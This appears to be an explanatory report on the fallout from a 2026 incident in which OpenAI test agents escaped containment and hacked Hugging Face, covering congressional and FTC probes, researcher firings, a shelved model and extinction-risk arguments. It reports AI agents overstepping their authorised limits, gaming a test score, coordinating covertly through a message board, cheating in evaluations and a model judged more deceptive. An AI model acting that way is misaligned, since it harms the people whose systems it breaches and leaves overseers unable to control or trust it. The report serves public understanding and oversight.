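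There is evidence of both real danger and manufactured panic. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in July that a model had tried to break into the institute's systems during a hacking test. According to Porcaro, the model was looking for answers to an impossible benchmark, much as OpenAI's agents were. The institute doesn't sell AI models, so the theory that companies spread fear to win customers or crush rivals does not explain its report.

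The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN 79* reported that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. The Center campaigns on AI risk and so has an interest in such stories, but OpenAI and Anthropic had little reason to admit to containment failures that exposed them to legal claims. If they had wanted to frighten people, they could have published a forecast with much less legal risk.

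Some sceptics objected that the models were only imitating the hacker stories and science fiction in their training data. Platformer called this beside the point. The origin of the behaviour matters to engineers who want to remove it, but it does not change the damage.

There are also good reasons not to exaggerate the danger. In OpenAI's later experiments, break-ins were far rarer when the models ran as they do in its commercial products, and Porcaro called the data taken in July "fairly benign". This evidence suggests that an ordinary customer's AI assistant is unlikely to attack anyone. It is less reassuring about the laboratories, where researchers test the strongest models with fewer restrictions.

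The Daily Wire fairly complained that Coxon had not explained how AI could get from hacking a website to destroying humanity. But its reassurance was too broad when it argued that most critical infrastructure, such as nuclear power plants, has an "air gap", a physical separation from the internet. Attackers can sometimes disrupt infrastructure without reaching its controls. In May 2021 criminals broke into the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, and the company shut down its main fuel pipeline for several days as a precaution, causing shortages across the south-eastern United States. An AI agent with similar access could do similar damage.

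Some conservatives accepted that the danger was real. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face hack shows why we shouldn’t trust AI* conceded that "doomers", who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, had a point in calling for more oversight. It also quoted OpenAI's prediction that such incidents would become "more commonplace" as models got better at hacking. That prediction could help OpenAI's business, since it sells AI for cyber defence, but the British institute's report and the incident at Anthropic are reasons to take it seriously.

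### Evidence about extinction

Extinction is a forecast, and no log or witness can confirm it in advance. Hubinger's fear concerns superintelligence, and for that to kill everyone, several things would have to happen:

1. Developers build AI far more capable than people.
2. That AI pursues aims that conflict with human survival.
3. People fail to notice or stop it in time.
4. The AI finds a practical way to kill everyone.

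If each of the four steps has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is about 6%. At 60% per step it is 13%, and at 20% it is less than 0.2%. Fairly ordinary disagreements about the steps can therefore produce very different overall estimates, and nobody has past cases to calculate the right figures from.

People inside the companies know more about the first step. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that labs work with models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on future models months ahead. Hubinger said that AI's ability to improve itself was advancing faster than Anthropic had expected. The public cannot easily check this, which is a good argument for letting independent evaluators see the same evidence.

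The July breach has some bearing on the second and third steps. The agents pursued a test score in ways their instructions ruled out, and OpenAI failed to notice. But aiming to pass a test is very different from aiming to kill people, and Hugging Face removed the agents within days of their entry. The breach is a small-scale example of lost control, but it is weak evidence of what a far more capable system would pursue or be able to do.

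The breach provides no evidence about the fourth step. The Daily Wire claimed that no one had quite explained how AI could kill the whole population. But it also quoted a warning from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that advanced AI could make harmful biological agents easier to create, and found that warning plausible. An engineered disease is one possible mechanism, though a disease could kill many people without coming close to killing everyone.

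The Daily Wire also argued that companies have no reason to end humanity because their leaders would die too. But Coxon and Hubinger fear an accident during a race, not a deliberate plan. A company can take a gamble that is bad for everyone, itself included, if its leaders think a rival will take it anyway.

The other argument was that AI experts have been wrong before. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would replace radiologists within about five years, and there are now more radiologists than ever. Hinton has said that cheaper scans led hospitals to do more of them, and that he had misunderstood how much else radiologists do. The post that the Daily Wire quoted added that AI's ability to read scans had improved about as expected. This is a useful warning about extinction estimates, because a researcher who can predict how fast AI will improve may still not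 know what the rest of the world will do with it. It does not show that the estimates are too high, since they could also be too low.

Trump's word "hoax" implies that the people who issued the warnings do not believe them, but the available evidence suggests they do. Coxon reportedly gave up shares to leave, and Hubinger volunteered that current models pose little risk, which someone trying to spread panic would be unlikely to do. Their sincerity is a reason to examine their arguments, but the 10% figure is still an estimate rather than a measurement.

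## October to December 2026: what followed

Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer his 16 questions. His subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September. Nine weeks after the deadline, there was no news coverage of a reply from OpenAI, a subpoena, a report or another hearing. OpenAI may still have replied, since companies often give documents to congressional investigators in private. In his earlier chatbot inquiry, Hawley's office had offered to discuss confidentiality agreements.

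The investigation had not yet visibly achieved its stated purpose. "The American people deserve to know the details of what went on," Hawley wrote to Altman (quoted in Solender and Curi, 2026, *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*). One of those details was who allowed the hacking tests to restart in July, which nobody appears to have answered publicly.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

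OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, became public in early October. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) linked the dismissals to the Hugging Face investigation. On 9 October the three published a letter responding to the allegations against them, and OpenAI replied with an internal memo and a public statement.

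*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports conflicting accounts from the two sides. OpenAI accused the researchers of a "breach of trust" and of breaking its rules on sensitive information, and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, but said that talking to METR was part of the job.

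Outsiders cannot settle which account is right, because the messages that would show it belong to OpenAI. Both could be partly true, since a company can have a legitimate rule about sensitive information and enforce it in a way that frightens other staff into silence. METR's inquiry had relied on long conversations with OpenAI researchers, so the next inquiry would be worse if researchers believed such conversations were risky, even if they were mistaken.

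Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded that AI companies alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is a little too strong, because Hugging Face announced the July breach before OpenAI knew it was responsible, and outside researchers found the agents' messages on public websites. But Nolan is right about events inside the laboratories, the ones Hawley was asking about. Hawley could have called the three researchers as witnesses, and a subpoena might have let them speak despite any duty of confidentiality to OpenAI.

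In late October, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman again, asking him to protect whistleblowers and maintain OpenAI's pause on its models until there was independent oversight, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). Neither this letter nor their August one obliged OpenAI to do anything.

### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was the first federal body known to have used legal compulsion over the safety incidents. On 14 October it sent civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was more than 50 pages long and covered documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi,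 2026).

A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw such a demand. If it refuses, the agency can ask a federal court to order it to comply. "We will engage constructively with the FTC," OpenAI said in a statement quoted in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). It did not announce a challenge to the demand. In August, the company had answered House Democrats by pointing them to its own publications, which would be a much riskier reply to a subpoena.

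The inquiry began over the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, so Hawley's September letter probably did not prompt it. The July breach almost certainly falls within its scope, but the FTC's legal question, unlike Hawley's, is whether practices are unfair or deceptive to consumers. Hugging Face's customers lost very little in July, which makes unfairness hard to show. The request for marketing materials suggests another possible case, that OpenAI told the public its systems were safer than its internal records showed.

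On 26 October the FTC went further and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It told Curi that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that day, and had warned them in its stock market filing that it would probably keep receiving a disproportionate share of government scrutiny. Curi thought the FTC's focus appeared to support this. Anthropic also said that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

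The FTC compelled OpenAI to produce documents, but its rival faced the most confirmed pressure. By early December the FTC had announced no penalty from the inquiry. The agency usually keeps what it collects confidential while it investigates, so it could learn the answers to many of Hawley's questions through the subpoenas without the public finding out.

States had already questioned OpenAI. On the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued the company for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The lawsuit could lead to penalties, but it is not about the breach.

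### Orders from the White House

Within a month of calling the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, President Trump had a Super Intelligence Force (SI Force) in place, co-led by FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson. In early October, in response to Anthropic's allegedly "fraudulent" use of government systems, the SI Force ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately and fix the problems behind them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SI Force later gave developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

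These are close to two measures Kate Klonick recommended in July, incident reporting and independent audits. If the White House enforces them, they will restrict OpenAI more than anything Congress did in the same months. But they are easier to undo than a law, because a president can usually withdraw an order without Congress.

The White House did not need to accept the warnings about human extinction from AI to object to a company's agents breaking into computers.

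### Congress after the election

The Senate talks that had looked most likely to produce a law stalled before October. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

More ambitious proposals appeared after it. By 4 December Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills on the most advanced AI:

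- the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican
- the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat
- a revised version of the FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan.

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues considered a remarkable shift in what was politically acceptable. Schiff's bill would go furthest by requiring companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues thought this would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law.

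Any of these would be a crackdown if it passed, but they came very late in the Congress. A bill that has not passed when a Congress ends in early January lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* said the existing bills, on subjects from copyright to kill switches, were still in committee, and treated them as a preview of the next Congress. The caucus in its headline may help build support, but it is an informal group of members and cannot issue subpoenas.

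Members of Congress also questioned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, at several hearings in the first week of December. Those hearings show that Congress could get the head of an AI company to appear. Four months earlier, House Democrats had asked the Speaker for hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies.

The Associated Press reported on 4 December, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), that Democrats had larger plans for January. Smith (2026) wrote in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the midterm results could bring tougher oversight and a federal standard, though not an end to the patchwork of state laws.

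Senator Sanders called AI a national emergency and repeated his demand for a pause in advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Greg Casar, who had introduced that ban with him in September, was ready by November to start with a narrower measure. He named a ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026).

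The narrower ban better targets the danger Evan Hubinger had described, of AI improving itself until it becomes superintelligent, and it would leave existing products alone. But it would be hard to define, because AI models already help engineers write and test software, including the software used to train their successors. The law would have to state how much help is too much. The ban also would not have prevented the July breach, which happened in a test of hacking ability.

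### GPT-6.1 Astra

New evidence about present AI systems came from OpenAI at the end of September. The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

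The first fault resembles the reports Senator Blumenthal raised in September about GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the series. The second resembles what went wrong in July, so the problem continued after the research prototype.

The decision seems unlikely to have been advertising, which is how some critics still regard OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-2 in 2019. A company gains little by announcing that its new product deceives people and ignores instructions, and the delay gave competitors time. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

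The tests measured one model's behavior in situations OpenAI designed, against a standard OpenAI set. Outsiders cannot tell from the decision how badly the model behaved or how strict the standard is. The result is good evidence that developers still struggle to keep advanced models within limits. It provides little evidence about the risk of extinction, because a model that oversteps its task in a test may lack both the ability and any tendency to attack humanity.

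### How often agents cheat

In early December 2026, Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI systems, published *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which each agent cheated across 25 scenarios. The results allow a comparison between developers, and the lowest and highest rates were far apart.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
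| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's other model cheated in only 8% of runs, so rates can differ greatly even between one company's models. This suggests that cheating is avoidable in capable AI and that developers can reduce it.

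OpenAI's first place is good news for the company that caused the July breach. It may reflect what OpenAI learned from the breach, though the scores alone don't establish the cause. A low cheating rate is also less reassuring when a company runs many agents. At a rate of 0.8%, about 80 of 10,000 agents would cheat, and they could pass their methods on to others, as agents did in July.

Gray Swan has a commercial interest in demand for testing, but that gives it no obvious reason to rank OpenAI first and xAI near the bottom. The larger uncertainty is whether agents behave the same way outside the 25 scenarios, especially if some agents can tell they are being tested.

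These figures bear on the second of the three claims in The Blaze's question, the one about present systems. Neither 0.8% nor 62.8% is a probability of extinction. An agent that cheats is usually trying to get credit for a task, and a cheating rate does not measure whether a model could or would kill everyone. For the same reason, OpenAI's low score does not show that a future superintelligence would be safe.

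### Higgins looks back at the breach

Eoin Higgins published his reassessment of the breach on 25 October. He wrongly claimed that the agents had not really been hacking, but much of the essay is about the language people used, and he had plenty of examples to draw on. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network had seen "a whole emergent AI society" in the agents' chat logs. A widely cited blog post described them as founding several "civilizations". Representative Ted Lieu, co-sponsor of the kill switch bill, wrote that they "selected a leader, had kamikaze agents, and executed an attack".

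Higgins blamed such statements on a willingness to repeat what AI companies say about the power of their products. He pointed to the Black Hat security conference in August, where OpenAI's Michael Dalton called the breach a "watershed moment for computer security".

"Civilizations" is a silly word for users of a message board. Lieu's description is lurid, but METR and Redwood did find that some agents coordinated the others and some sacrificed their own chances of passing. Higgins had a stronger case about a claim by Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, that AI models would think of communicating by heating and cooling their chips to escape human detection. The agents in July used a message board, a far simpler method.

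The essay's main argument starts from Dalton's statement that agents can do only what their privileges and connections allow. Higgins concluded that OpenAI had either permitted the agents to reach Hugging Face or built its restrictions badly. OpenAI's own report supports the second possibility, and Casar had made the same complaint in September. But bad restrictions do not show that the agents were following orders, and the agents' written instructions ruled out the attack.

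Higgins also wrote that the agents coordinated as instructed and left messages that engineers could follow, as they were programmed to do. According to OpenAI, however, the agents were supposed to work alone, and staff did not understand the message board at first. The House Democrats had made a similar point in August, in a letter published by the Office of Congressman Casar, when they said that some of the agents' actions "were not required to complete the task".

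Higgins's best argument is that OpenAI limited METR's inquiry, so readers should be sceptical of its conclusions. Blumenthal had objected to the same limits. He added that researchers had since discovered nearly 20,000 posts, which he took as evidence of a broader operation than OpenAI had acknowledged. This supports Higgins's doubts about the inquiry but weakens his view that people had overreacted, because the missing evidence made the agents' unauthorised activity look larger.

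Higgins cited other arguments that people are responsible, including one in a September analysis in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Casey Newton had already answered that argument in July, saying that a company can be to blame for what its models do and still not fully control them.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Republican suspicion of the companies' warnings continued through the autumn. In early October Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of an "alarmist approach" ahead of the company's share sale and called his comments "panic-inducing" (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*). The timing fits the theory that fear sells AI, since investors may take a warning about a powerful technology as a sign that it will be profitable. But Anthropic also had to tell investors about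 the FTC inquiry, which drew on the same public alarm, so the warnings could have raised or lowered its share price.

Amodei went into more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which proposed a law for the companies that build the most advanced AI. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause.

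Axios (December 2026) reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Anthropic already has staff who assess risks and work with outside testers, so a duty to do so would be easier for it to meet than for a new competitor. The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would slow whichever company had just made the largest advance, and Anthropic is among the companies most likely to do so. Government power to block training would also let an administration already in conflict with Anthropic block the company's own models.

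Sacks's objection is also awkward for the White House, because the SI Force had ordered developers to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. If compulsory outside testing favours the largest companies, it does so whether Amodei or the government proposes it. The charge of capture would be more convincing if it came with details of who would write the tests and which companies the law would exempt.

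### What the polls measured

In a poll published on 8 October, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (AP-NORC, October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both parties said "too fast", which put many Republican voters closer to Hawley than to Speaker Johnson.

Many Americans also worried about human survival. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) cited a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten it. That figure combines two levels of concern and does not mean that 73% expected a catastrophe. Newsweek reported Quinnipiac results showing that 91% wanted the government to set safety guardrails for AI and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies.

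That distrust complicates the theory of manufactured panic. If most Americans do not trust the people who run AI companies, the public is unlikely to be afraid only because those people issued warnings. News coverage and people's own experience of AI may have contributed as much. But Quinnipiac polled in the month when Jacob Coxon resigned and the argument about the breach was fiercest, and one poll cannot show how much of the concern existed before then.

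Polls also cannot establish whether the danger is real, because most respondents had no more access to the laboratories' evidence than Congress did. The results matter more for the prospects of legislation, since they show members of both parties that few voters would punish them for regulating AI.
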